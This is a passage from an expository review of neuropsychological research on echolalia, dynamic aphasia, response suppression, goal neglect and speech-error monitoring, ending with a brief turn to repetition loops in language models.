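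Both patients knew that they were echoing but could not stop. Both said, "I can't stop repeating what you say," and the woman often announced "Now, I shut up" and carried on talking. But they had little insight into related habits, such as the man's automatic writing of things he saw or heard and the woman's reading aloud of street signs.

Berthier and colleagues propose that the disease had weakened a circuit linking the midbrain, the basal ganglia and the upper inner part of the frontal lobes. They think this made it hard for the patients to produce their own speech and removed the restraint on the repetition system. Standard scans showed shrinkage in the midbrain and the frontal area, but they did not do the detailed structural and functional imaging needed to test the mechanism, and they had no post-mortem findings.

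Two people with the same disease cannot show how common this pattern is, and these two had several problems at once. They scored 3 and 5 on a test of understanding hints, on which healthy people average 18, so they may have misjudged what the other speaker wanted. Both also struggled to produce their own sentences, so they may have had few responses of their own to compete with the echoes, like the woman with carbon monoxide poisoning.

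### Echoes that communicate

Many echoes involve no failure of control. *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective* (McFayden, Kennison and Bowers, 2022) points out that toddlers often echo while learning to talk, and that adults repeat each other's words to show they are listening. People with aphasia may use a mitigated echo to gain time, go over the meaning of a question or contradict the speaker. Berthier and colleagues accept that milder forms of echolalia can be voluntary and need not involve faulty inhibition.

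Much of the evidence for communicative echolalia comes from autistic people. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* recounts that Leo Kanner, who wrote some of the first descriptions of autism, called their echolalia "semantically and conversationally valueless", and that for decades clinicians tried to reduce it. The researcher Barry Prizant later observed that echoes made sense to caregivers who knew the source of the phrases. *How do we reconcile the seemingly contradictory theories of Gestalt language processing* describes an autistic youth who used "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" as a greeting.

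In *Functional echolalia in autism speech*, Xie, Pascual and Oakley (2023) showed 24 pictures to eight autistic boys in China, aged three to six, and asked what each picture showed and what the thing or person did. One boy named a toilet with the stock phrase "go to the restroom". Another said that a bowl was for "eat spaghetti", a line from the cartoon *Peppa Pig*. A third example came from a boy who echoed the question "Who's this?" and then answered, "This is a chef". The researchers think the echo helped him search for the word. They found only two echoes with no apparent purpose, but this result may not hold elsewhere because they had chosen talkative boys who echoed and pictures that go with stock phrases. They also relied partly on parents and therapists to interpret the echoes.

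A child could use a phrase appropriately without understanding each word in it. Mathée-Scott, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) tested this with two autistic children in *A novel method for examining autistic children's comprehension of individual words*. They showed the children two pictures on a screen and named one, using words from the children's own echoes, such as "froggy" from "Jump like a froggy". Across the different kinds of trial, the children spent 67 to 86 percent of their looking time on the named picture, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

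This small result is relevant to gestalt language processing, a theory popular among speech therapists that some children first learn phrases whole, without breaking them into parts. Its defenders could reply that these two children had already moved past that stage. Lorang, Mathée-Scott and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to Blanc and Colleagues' Viewpoint on Gestalt Language Processing*, argue that existing research contradicts the theory. Echoes can carry meaning whether or not the theory is right.

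Some echoes from the two patients with progressive supranuclear palsy may also have been useful. Most of the woman's echoes were mitigated, the form that can give a person time to take in a question. Her statement that she could not stop is therefore better evidence of failed control than the number of times she echoed.

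## Producing a response and suppressing one

The two echoing patients with progressive supranuclear palsy could hardly begin a sentence of their own, and they could not stop themselves from repeating other people's. These problems may have come from two faults or from one. To find out, researchers look for people who have one problem without the other.

### Dynamic aphasia

Both patients had dynamic aphasia. People with this condition can read, understand speech, name objects and repeat words, but they rarely start a conversation or put their own thoughts into words, according to *A Brief Executive Language Screen for Frontal Aphasia*. *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia* reports that the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria attributed the condition to a lack of "verbal initiative".

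Levy, Greicius and colleagues (2025), in *Role for Left Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Generated, but not Externally Cued*, describe a very similar problem in one of their co-authors, the linguist Edwin Ko. When he was 31, surgeons removed a tumour from the upper inner part of his left frontal lobe. Two days later he scored 9.6 out of 10 for naming pictures and 9.2 for repetition, and he could describe a simple picture with "The girl is kicking the boy". But when the examiner asked what he remembered of the operation, he said a few words between long pauses and then stopped. He also struggled to tell a doctor what a linguist does. A colleague noticed that he could keep using a word once someone else had supplied it. He had largely recovered a month later.

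Ko was one of 307 people in the study who had surgery on the left half of the brain. In 18 of them, the surgeons had removed tissue mainly from one area of the inner frontal lobe. Nine of these 18 had much less fluent spontaneous speech than their other language scores would suggest, compared with ten of the remaining 289. The problem was about 14 times as common after surgery in this area, but that ratio is probably too high because Levy and colleagues used the same patients to identify the area.

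In 1998 Robinson, Blair and Cipolotti proposed that people with dynamic aphasia cannot choose between competing responses. A picture of a girl kicking a boy suggests one sentence, while a question about the weekend suggests dozens of about equal strength. If these candidates inhibit one another and nothing favours any of them, none becomes strong enough to say, and the person stays silent. If the proposal is right, patients should be better at completing "The captain stayed with the sinking..." than "It's good to be...", which has many possible endings. Berthier and colleagues found this pattern in the two echoing patients.

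Robinson, Shallice and Cipolotti (2005), in *A failure of high level verbal response selection in progressive dynamic aphasia*, describe another patient who fits the proposal. The patient's brain had shrunk mainly in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the outer side of the frontal lobe that includes Broca's area. The patient could still invent drawings, gestures and movements, so the difficulty was specific to language. It may extend beyond speaking, however. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* reports that people with damage to the same fold also have trouble matching words to pictures when an earlier answer reappears as a wrong option.

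Other researchers think that some patients lack energization, the effort needed to start a response and keep it going without an outside prompt. Lacking it should affect more than language. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* (Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which patients with damage to the upper inner frontal lobes did poorly on eight tests of generating words or designs. Ko's surgery was in this region. Levy and colleagues found no link between his kind of difficulty and the left inferior frontal gyrus, although enough of their patients had damage there to detect one. Their short language tests could not distinguish poor selection from poor energization, and each may explain some patients' difficulties.

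If the selection account is right, producing a response and suppressing one partly overlap, because saying even an ordinary sentence requires selecting it over competing sentences. A person who cannot make that selection would say nothing when the candidates are equally strong, and would wrongly give the obvious response when the task calls for a much weaker one.

### The Hayling test after brain damage

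Burgess and Shallice found that patients with frontal damage took longer than other patients to finish sentences sensibly in part one of the Hayling test. In part two, which calls for an unrelated word, they more often gave words related to the sentence. Patients with one of these problems did not necessarily have the other.

In *Verbal suppression and strategy use* (2015), Robinson, Cipolotti and colleagues gave the test to 60 patients with frontal damage, 30 with damage further back and 40 healthy people. Errors in part two were again specific to frontal damage, but slowness in part one was not. Patients in all the frontal groups sometimes said the word they were supposed to avoid, such as "oven" after "The dough was put in the hot...". Only the right lateral group, whose damage was on the outer side of the right frontal lobe, also made an unusual number of subtler errors, such as "bread".

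In 2012 Volle and colleagues linked slow responses in part two to damage in the right inferior frontal gyrus. Hornberger and Bertoux (2015) point out in *Right lateral prefrontal cortex* that the same study also linked suppression problems to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. Robinson and colleagues tested no patients with orbitofrontal damage, so their results could not show whether the right lateral area was special.

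Cipolotti and colleagues responded with new data from 25 frontal patients, 24 of whom had tumours, and 28 healthy people. Eleven patients had damage centred on one of the two areas in dispute. The table gives each group's median, with the range in brackets. The extra time is the total for the 15 sentences in part two minus the total for part one.

| Group | Correct answers in part two, out of 15 | Extra time in part two, in seconds |
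|---|---|---|
| Healthy people (28) | 13 (5 to 15) | 14.5 (−14 to 63) |
| Right lateral damage (5) | 4 (1 to 14) | 42 (38 to 70) |
| Orbitofrontal damage (6) | 9 (6 to 14) | 23.5 (−7 to 40) |

The right lateral patients did worse, but the difference depends on very few people. Four of the five right lateral patients gave four or fewer correct answers, while the fifth gave 14, as many as the best orbitofrontal patient. The 11 patients can be divided into groups of five and six in 462 ways. The reported probability of 0.037 means that about 17 of those divisions would give a difference at least this large, so different scores from one or two patients could have made the result non-significant.

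The two patient groups had the same median score on a reasoning test, which makes a general decline in the right lateral group a less likely explanation. But the researchers tested the groups an average of only 12 and 18 days after the damage or operation, when some effects may have been temporary. The comparison supports a role for the right lateral area, but it can't show that the orbitofrontal cortex has none. Volle's evidence for an orbitofrontal role was also limited, since only two patients had damage in the critical part of that area. An earlier study by Hornberger's group had found that errors in part two were associated with shrinkage in the orbitofrontal cortex and other areas in 14 people with frontotemporal dementia, which rarely affects only one part of the brain.

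Patients with the reverse pattern, slow to produce a word but able to suppress one, would show that part two is not simply the harder part. Schumacher, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2022), in *Assessing executive functions in post-stroke aphasia*, come close to finding them. Of 27 people with aphasia after a left hemisphere stroke, 70 percent were abnormally slow in part one, but only 4 percent had abnormally low accuracy in part two. This looks like a double dissociation when taken with the results from the right lateral patients. But if aphasia makes "ship" slow to come to mind, there is less of a response to suppress, so good accuracy in part two may be poor evidence that the person can suppress a strong one.

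Schumacher and colleagues also ran a principal components analysis, which separated the Hayling scores into one component for suppression and another for initiation. This adds little evidence that the two are separate, because their version of the analysis forces the components to be uncorrelated and the scores were poorly suited to it.

### A broken inhibitor or a missing strategy

Robinson and colleagues suggested in 2015 that some patients say "ship" in part two because they never find a strategy, such as naming objects in the room, and so have no other word ready. On this account, the error need not mean that whatever normally holds the obvious word back is damaged. The frontal patients as a whole gave fewer correct answers that reflected a strategy, but the difference was statistically significant only in the right lateral group.

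An example with invented numbers shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose "The dough was put in the hot..." activates three words, and the person says the most active one.

| What happens | "oven" | "bread" | "table" | Word spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 90 | 60 | 10 | "oven" |
| An inhibitor pushes down "oven" | 5 | 60 | 10 | "bread" |
| The person looks at a table and plans to name it | 90 | 60 | 100 | "table" |

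Suppressing the most obvious word only makes room for the next most obvious one. (A filter that blocks a language model's most probable word has the same limitation.) Looking at the table solves the problem without suppressing "oven". On this simple model, a patient without a strategy says "oven" if the inhibitor is broken and "bread" if it works. The subtle errors of the right lateral patients would then suggest that they lacked a strategy.

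Defenders of the inhibition account can reply that a healthy inhibitor suppresses every word connected with the sentence. If "oven" and "bread" both fall below 10, a healthy person says "table" without needing a strategy. On this account, a patient who says "bread" has a weak inhibitor that stopped only the strongest word. The kind of error alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

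Giving patients a strategy is a more direct test. If they had merely failed to think of one, they should improve, and Moore and colleagues cite a study in which strategy training did help people overcome suppression failures. The echoing man also improved greatly when he could read out a number, while the woman did not. But a number in plain view competes strongly with "ship" and might win even if the inhibitor were damaged, so improvement doesn't show that the inhibitor works. Continued failure is better evidence of a suppression problem, if the person understands and remembers the instructions.

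The timing of errors could also help. Someone whose inhibitor has failed should say the obvious word quickly, whereas someone searching for an alternative should hesitate and then fall back on it. Cipolotti and colleagues' right lateral patients needed a median of 42 extra seconds in part two, nearly three seconds per sentence, which fits a search. But a long struggle to suppress a word could also slow responses, and the researchers did not report error times separately.

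Their evidence about strategy is also less direct than it seems. Researchers infer a strategy from correct answers, for instance when a person names a visible object, but most of the right lateral patients gave too few correct answers for this analysis. Cipolotti and colleagues instead inferred a strategy problem from the small number of correct answers and the long response times. However, a broken inhibitor would also lead to few correct answers.

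Tests other than the Hayling test give each explanation some support. Hornberger and Bertoux mention a study in which patients with right frontal damage had trouble using and changing strategies on a non-verbal problem-solving task, where there was no sentence to suggest a wrong word. But damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus impairs performance on the stop-signal task, which requires a person to cancel a movement that has already started and leaves little room for strategy.

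Hornberger and Bertoux suggest that the common factor is keeping a goal active. A person who briefly loses the goal "say something unrelated" will give the obvious word, and a person who loses the goal "stop when you hear the tone" will keep moving. This predicts that patients will mix good answers with bad ones, and that a reminder before each sentence should help. A record of which sentences each patient failed would be enough to check the first prediction.

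A person can fail to follow a goal without forgetting it. In the study of 53 patients with frontal lobe damage by Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues, some patients broke the rules of a word-generation test that they clearly understood. Damage to the left dorsal anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was associated with more rule breaks. The researchers suspect a problem with resolving conflict or monitoring responses.

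### Whether inhibition is a single ability

Psychologists often describe the Hayling test, the Stroop test and stopping tasks as measures of inhibition. If inhibition is a single ability, people who do badly on one of these tests should tend to do badly on the others.

Moore and colleagues gave the Hayling and Stroop tests to 66 people within a few weeks of a first stroke and to 70 healthy people. In part two of the Hayling test, the patients averaged 8.5 correct answers and the healthy group 11.4. A strategy was evident in 43 percent of the patients' correct answers and 63 percent of the healthy group's. The standard Stroop measure of interference did not distinguish the groups. It divides the time to name the ink colour of conflicting words by the time to name the colour of dots, and the average ratios were 2.27 and 2.15.

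The two tests also identified mostly different patients. Five patients had abnormal interference on the Stroop test and 14 had an abnormal slowdown in part two of the Hayling test, but only one had both. If the two problems were unrelated, about one patient would have both by chance (5 × 14 / 66 ≈ 1.1). Scores for interference and suppression time did not correlate significantly.

*Inhibition processes are dissociable and lateralized in human prefrontal cortex*, a 2016 paper by Cipolotti's group, reports a similar result in patients with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex. The patients did poorly on both the Hayling and Stroop tests, even after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. After that adjustment, scores on one test no longer predicted scores on the other. Poor suppression on the Hayling test was associated with damage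 on the right, and poor Stroop performance with damage on the left.

These results suggest at least two kinds of inhibition, but some researchers doubt that the brain needs a special inhibiting process. In 2001 Miller and Cohen argued that the prefrontal cortex keeps goals active, which strengthens the responses that serve them. The goal of naming ink colours strengthens "green", and "red" loses the competition without being directly suppressed. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system partly works this way, but it can also reduce a schema's activation. On Miller and Cohen's view, "inhibition" describes the result of the competition, and two inhibition tasks may have no more in common than any two tasks with different goals.

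Brain imaging gives this view some support. *Recent advances in understanding neural systems* (2015) describes an experiment that compared stopping a response with making a second response to the same kind of signal. If the right inferior frontal gyrus were specialised for inhibition, it should be active only when people stop. But activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex overlapped heavily in the two conditions, so this region may respond to any signal that calls for a change of plan. It could still do something different in each condition, since overlapping activity doesn't show what the cells are doing.

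Those who believe in a general ability to inhibit responses can reply that the Stroop test may be a poor measure of it, as Moore and colleagues themselves argue. If people can name the ink without suppressing a word, then the weak relation with the Hayling test reflects a problem with the Stroop test and is not evidence about how many kinds of inhibition there are.

Unreliable scores can also hide a real relationship. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

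observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test ranks people identically each time. With a true correlation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.5 for each test, the observed correlation would be only 0.35. Measures of inhibition are especially vulnerable because they often subtract one time from another or divide one by the other, which combines the errors in both.

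Schumacher and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.34 between Hayling suppression and the control component of the Stroop test. It was not statistically significant, but only 17 people completed both tests, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. Moore and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss, because simpler measures from the same two tests, such as the times to name dots and to finish ordinary sentences, did correlate. Still, simple times are usually more reliable than comparisons between times.

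Controlling for fluid intelligence may also remove part of what the researchers are looking for. Some psychologists think that intelligence tests and executive tests draw on the same general control system. If so, subtracting intelligence scores removes much of the ability that executive tasks share, and what remains will look specific to each task.

A larger study of 344 people with localised brain damage did find a common factor across its tests of cognitive control (Gläscher and colleagues, 2012). *Going off the rails* also cites work in which healthy people who were good at selecting relevant meanings tended to do well on executive tests that did not involve meaning.

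But a shared factor could be the ability to keep a goal active just as easily as inhibition, and Friedman and Robbins's scheme has no component specific to inhibition. Roberts and Husain (2015), in *A dissociation between stopping and switching actions following a lesion*, describe a patient with damage to a small area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe who had trouble switching from one planned action to another but could withhold an action normally. If both tasks depend on keeping a goal active, this patient must have lost something more specific.

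## Noticing an error and correcting it

Some patients can repeat an instruction word for word while failing to follow it, though they are often able to make the movements it requires. Either they don't notice their errors, or they notice them and can't correct them.

### A patient who could repeat the instruction

*An experimental analysis of the behavioral disturbance produced by a left frontal arachnoidal endothelioma* (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964) describes a patient called Zav, a 43-year-old office worker in Moscow with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes, mainly the left. She articulated clearly, named objects and repeated whole sentences, but in conversation she often echoed the examiner's question or perseverated on an earlier answer.

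The examiner asked her to shake hands three times, but she went on shaking. When he asked what she was supposed to do, she answered correctly, "Shake hands 3 times," but again shook many times. He then told her to say "one-two" and shake twice. Sometimes she said the words without moving or couldn't stop shaking after saying them.

The tumour also affected areas that control movement, which may explain part of this. But she had similar trouble when she only had to tap or raise a hand. When told "When I tap once, you tap twice", she repeated the instruction and tapped once, but insisted that she had tapped "the correct number of times". When she had to answer a raised finger with a fist, she raised a finger.

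In these tasks she might have been unable to resist copying the examiner. But copying can't explain what happened when the signal was a drawing of a cross and she had to tap once. She did nothing, then said that she had tapped. The researchers next moved her hand each time the cross appeared. She soon began to tap by herself, but a short interruption undid this.

In another task she had to raise her left hand at "one" and her right hand at "two". She first practised just saying "left" or "right", and made no mistakes in eight attempts. When she had to move as well, she said "right" but raised her left hand or kept still.

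Luria and colleagues checked whether she had trouble taking in instructions. They laid out between two and twelve patterns and asked her to name them all and then choose a particular one. She did this easily, however many there were. They concluded that much of her difficulty was in comparing the result of an action with the instruction. When she judged her own responses, she seemed to compare them with the examiner's movement instead, and said "correct" if she and the examiner had both raised a finger.

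She did notice some errors. When asked to continue a row of one black and two white draughts pieces, she laid out the wrong pattern. The examiner asked whether it was right, and she compared it with the model and changed it to another wrong pattern. She succeeded only when she had a written list with the word "black" in black and "white" in white, which let her copy the colours directly.

The researchers also had her watch a third person make deliberate mistakes. She noticed some of them, but the results were inconclusive, and her condition worsened before they could repeat the test. Another patient with frontal damage was better at judging other people's errors than his own.

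The case is good evidence that a person can state a rule and still fail to act on it. It is weaker evidence about which part of the brain is responsible, because the tumour was about seven centimetres long, the whole left hemisphere was swollen, and Zav. died a day after surgery. Luria and colleagues urged caution for these reasons, although they had checked their observations on other patients.

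### Goal neglect

The psychologist John Duncan found a milder form of the same problem in healthy people. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) calls it goal neglect and defines it as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". An earlier project report by Baddeley and Duncan, *The central executive component of working memory*, gives the example of a patient who had scissors and string in front of him and instructions not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and carried on while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

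Such moments are hard to study because they are unpredictable, so the researchers designed a task that produces them more often. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers flash side by side on a screen, five pairs every two seconds. The person reads out the letters on one side and ignores the numbers. At the start, the screen shows which side to watch. After the tenth pair, a plus sign means "watch the right from now on" and a minus sign means "watch the left".

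Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the plus and minus signs throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could still state the rule afterwards. Most people who used the signs did so early. Sixty passed the first set of four trials and 14 more passed the second, but only one of the remaining 16 passed the third.

The 15 could still follow the rule. Before the next trials, the experimenters asked everyone to repeat it. After each trial, they also asked half the participants which sign they had seen and whether they had responded correctly. Seven of the 15 began to use the signs within eight trials. In a separate group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters eventually pointed out every error, and everyone who had been ignoring the signs started to follow them.

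Five of seven patients with frontal head injuries also ignored the signs in the first 12 trials. Baddeley and Duncan tried various prompts on them but did not report the results, so the patients' neglect may have been harder to correct than the healthy adults'.

Goal neglect was closely related to fluid intelligence. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a problem-solving test failed, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average did, although few people scored that low or that high. Duncan and colleagues concluded that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes.

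When people neglect a goal, an older one may take over. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes a 70-year-old man with frontotemporal dementia who spent a minute listing words that began with "p" and then had to list animals. He named several animals, but after naming one that began with "p", he listed only "p" words that were not animals. A healthy 70-year-old lawyer made the same mistake. A response that fits both rules seems to reactivate the old one, which could be one cause of stuck-in-set perseveration.

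Other patients neglect goals over much longer periods. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with injuries to the prefrontal cortex who were given several fairly simple, open-ended tasks to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. The patients scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. Yet all three had severe difficulty with the combined tasks and typically spent too long on one.

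Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it later unless something in front of them prompted it. A half-finished task provides no prompt to leave it and start the next one.

There is evidence that general intelligence does not account for all such failures. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of people with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the patients no longer did worse than healthy people at card sorting, but they still did worse at managing several tasks.

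### Card sorters who were told the rules

To correct an error, a person has to detect that something is wrong, know what to do instead, and do it. A patient who fails at any step will keep making the error. One way to find the failed step is to supply the others from outside.

Stuss and colleagues gave a card-sorting test to patients with frontal damage and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients sorted the cards in three stages, with more help each time.

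| Stage | Cards | What the examiner told the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Whether each match was correct |
| 2 | 64 | Also that the possible rules were colour, shape and number |
| 3 | 64 | Also the first rule, and a warning each time the rule changed |

In stage two, patients with damage to the dorsolateral area or the upper inner part of the frontal lobes knew the possible rules but still completed fewer of them than healthy people and made more perseverative errors. Many had already named the three rules without help. Stuss and colleagues concluded that most of these patients had the knowledge but had trouble using it.

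The warnings in stage three helped much more. These patients completed more than twice as many rules as in stage two and perseverated less. But they still tended to do worse than the other patients, most of whom now performed almost perfectly.

Patients with damage to the lower inner part of the frontal lobes did well in stage one, but in stage two they more often lost a rule they had been following correctly. They made an average of 2.6 such errors in 64 cards, compared with 1.7 in the 128 cards of stage one. The problem almost disappeared in stage three. Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made these patients think about something they had been doing automatically.

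The warnings helped, which suggests that many patients had not treated "incorrect" as a sign that the rule had changed. Practice may also have helped, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because even in stage three the patients had to find the new rule by trial and error. But some patients repeated the exact choice that the examiner had just called incorrect, even though they did not need to detect the error themselves and any different choice would have been better. Very few patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did this.

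The other cases fail at different steps. Zav. often missed her errors, and when she did notice one she could not always correct it. The healthy adults who ignored the plus and minus signs recovered once someone else pointed out their mistakes. The two echoing patients with progressive supranuclear palsy knew that they were echoing and still could not stop. An alarm would have helped the healthy adults but not the echoing patients. (Language models can also state a rule and break it, and the same question arises about which step has failed.)

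### How speakers catch their own slips

Speech is useful for studying error detection because speakers often correct themselves without help, as in "dog... I mean cat". According to *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, people with aphasia who detect their own errors tend to benefit more from therapy.

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt proposed that speakers catch their own slips with the system they use to understand other people. In an outer loop, they listen to their own voice. In an inner loop, the comprehension system receives the planned sounds of a word before the speaker says it.

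*Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) defends a version of this account and reviews the evidence for an inner loop. Speakers can break off as little as 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error, too soon to have heard it. They also catch errors when noise drowns out their voice. In one experiment, people made fewer slips when a slip would have produced a swear word, but a measure of sweating rose on those trials, as if they had noticed the word and held it back.

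Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed a different inner monitor in 2011. They accept that people listen to their own voice, but argue that the production system itself gives the warning before a word comes out. When a person sees a picture of a cat, the words "cat" and "dog" both become active, and the person says the more active one. A small gap in activation means that conflict is high and an error is more likely. The monitor only has to register the size of the gap. An example with invented numbers shows how this works and how brain damage could disable it.

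| Speaker | "cat" | "dog" | Word spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, correct | 80 | 30 | "cat" | 50 |
| Healthy, slip | 50 | 55 | "dog" | 5 |
| Weak connections, correct | 32 | 28 | "cat" | 4 |
| Weak connections, slip | 28 | 32 | "dog" | 4 |

A healthy speaker who rejects any word with a gap below 10 will catch the slip and keep the correct word. In the speaker with weak connections, the gap is small whether the word is right or wrong. Using the same threshold, this speaker would reject correct words too, and lowering it to avoid that would let slips through.

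The account therefore predicts that people will be worst at detecting the errors they make most often. Nozari and colleagues found this in people with aphasia. Those with weak connections from meanings to words missed many of their wrong words, and those with weak connections from words to sounds missed many of their wrong sounds. *Role of the lateral prefrontal cortex in speech monitoring* reports that the model successfully predicted error detection in 29 patients who named pictures.

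Roelofs objects that these patients may have used the outer loop. The researchers counted an error as detected when a patient said something like "dog... no", and by then the patient could have heard the mistake. Testing the patients with their voices masked by noise would help settle this.

The main argument against Levelt's account is that some people have impaired comprehension or impaired error detection without the other. If speakers monitor themselves with the comprehension system, those who understand speech poorly should also miss their own errors. Two studies of people with aphasia, one by Nickels and Howard and the other by Nozari and colleagues, found no correlation between the two abilities, but a third, with 48 patients, did find one.

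Individual patients show the dissociation in both directions. One man understood speech well but missed many of his own errors. Therapy improved his error detection but not his naming. A woman with severe auditory agnosia, an inability to recognise sounds, could not identify typing, a mooing cow or familiar tunes, yet she still monitored her own speech. She could also pick out pictures whose names rhymed, so her inner speech seemed to work.

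Roelofs replies that monitoring takes more than comprehension. The speaker must also compare the word they understood with the one they intended, and the man may have lost the ability to do this. In the woman, damage may have cut off sounds from outside but spared the inner loop. Both explanations are plausible, but if a patient with good comprehension can monitor badly and one with poor comprehension can monitor well, a missing correlation between comprehension and monitoring no longer counts against the theory.

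Nozari's account can also explain why the expected relation between production and monitoring might not appear. In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, Nozari agrees that correlations in aphasia are unreliable and adds that a patient can change how much conflict they tolerate before rejecting a word, which could hide the relation.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can listen to inner speech while talking. Nozari and colleagues think this would be like hearing a constant echo. Roelofs answers that the inner loop carries a word's sounds in a more abstract form than the voice does. He cites an experiment in which people counted aloud while mentally searching an unrelated word for a sound. Their responses showed the same pattern as when they were silent.

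Levelt's and Nozari's accounts differ partly on how separate a monitor has to be. In Levelt's account, a second system checks what the first has planned, much as an AI critic checks a draft. In Nozari's, the error signal comes from the state of the production system, so damage to production can also impair error detection.

### Conflict monitoring and the anterior cingulate cortex

Nozari and colleagues took the idea of conflict from research on simpler choices. In the flanker task, a person sees a row of five arrows and presses a button to show which way the middle one points. People respond more slowly when the other arrows point the opposite way, but this slowing is usually smaller if the arrows also conflicted on the previous trial.

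Matthew Botvinick and colleagues explained this with conflict monitoring theory. In this theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects competition between responses and signals that more control is needed. Another part of the brain then increases attention to the task, so the next conflict disrupts performance less.

Brain imaging seemed to confirm the division between monitoring and control. In *Dissociating the Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Cognitive Control*, MacDonald, Cohen and colleagues scanned people during a version of the Stroop test and reported a double dissociation, linking the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to applying control and the anterior cingulate to monitoring performance. But a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. If the anterior cingulate is the conflict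 monitor, people who have lost it should fail to adjust after conflict.

Fellows and Farah tested patients with cingulate damage in 2005. According to *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, these patients adjusted normally to changes in conflict on both the Stroop test and a go/no-go task. Other patients with cingulate damage still slowed down after an error, as healthy people do.

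One reply is that most patients have damage on only one side, and nearby tissue may take over. The neuroimaging blogger Jahn points out that one of Fellows and Farah's patients had extensive cingulate damage on both sides and performed like the others. The opposite cingulate is therefore unlikely to have compensated in this patient, but other areas could have.

A 2012 study by Sheth and colleagues, which Andy's Brain Blog (2012) sets against Fellows and Farah's, is a stronger reply. Sheth and colleagues tested six people who had an operation that removes a small part of the anterior cingulate. Afterwards, the previous trial's difficulty no longer had its usual effect on the next response, as the theory predicts.

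Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, found the opposite. They gave six patients a task similar to card sorting in which two rules could conflict. Patients with more cingulate damage adapted normally after conflict, while dorsolateral damage eliminated this adaptation. This supports the theory's claim that the dorsolateral cortex applies control, but not its claim that the cingulate detects conflict. With so few patients in each study, differences in the tasks or the exact site of damage could explain the disagreement.

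*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test, with 176 patients who had damage to one side of the brain. Damage to the outer side of the left frontal lobe predicted poor Stroop performance, and adding information about the cingulate did not improve the prediction. The cingulate did matter when the patients listed words beginning with "s", so the study included enough damage there to detect an effect.

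The result is strong evidence that people can do the Stroop test without an intact cingulate, but weaker evidence about adjustment after conflict. Every word in this version conflicted with its ink colour, and the score was the number of colours a patient named in two minutes, so the score could not show changes from one trial to the next. Cipolotti and colleagues reply that losing a conflict monitor should lower the overall score too. But a person might keep control high throughout simply because the instructions had warned them about the conflict.

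Other evidence suggests that the cingulate does more than register conflict. Roelofs describes an experiment in which it became active when people received a cue about what kind of trial to expect, before any conflict arose. He thinks it helps to apply and adjust control. He also cites studies that added neutral trials, which contain no distracting response. Interference was just as large after neutral trials as after conflicting ones, and larger only after trials in which everything agreed. People may therefore relax after an easy trial instead of tightening control after a hard one.

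The cingulate may have a clearer role in the first moments after an error. When people make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal called the error-related negativity, which researchers usually trace to this region. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) studied seven patients with damage to the front of the cingulate. This signal was impaired, but the patients could still report their errors aloud. So the early signal is not necessary for noticing a mistake, though it may allow a faster correction.

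Cipolotti and colleagues also question the idea of a conflict monitor. They argue that whether two responses conflict depends on the person's goal, so a monitor would need information about what the goal requires. But the controller is supposed to work that out, so the monitor would already need the answer before it could send the controller a signal.

Nozari's model suggests that a monitor could detect a likely error without identifying the correct word. It could respond to a small gap in activation between "cat" and "dog", as long as small gaps usually accompany errors, a relation the brain could learn from experience. But the gap would be equally small whichever word the speaker was about to say, so the monitor could prompt a second attempt without supplying the correct word.

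## Repetition and copying in language models

Language models can also get stuck in a repetition loop, in which they keep producing the same or nearly the same text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe a small model that had to arrange twelve letters into six two-letter words. It counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating how each word is formed and never reached an answer.

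Language models can repeat the same text in a loop, which looks like perseveration, and they also copy text from their prompts, which looks like echolalia. Knowing what causes each behaviour helps show how far the likeness goes.

### How a loop sustains itself

According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, each repetition of a stretch of text makes another repetition more likely.

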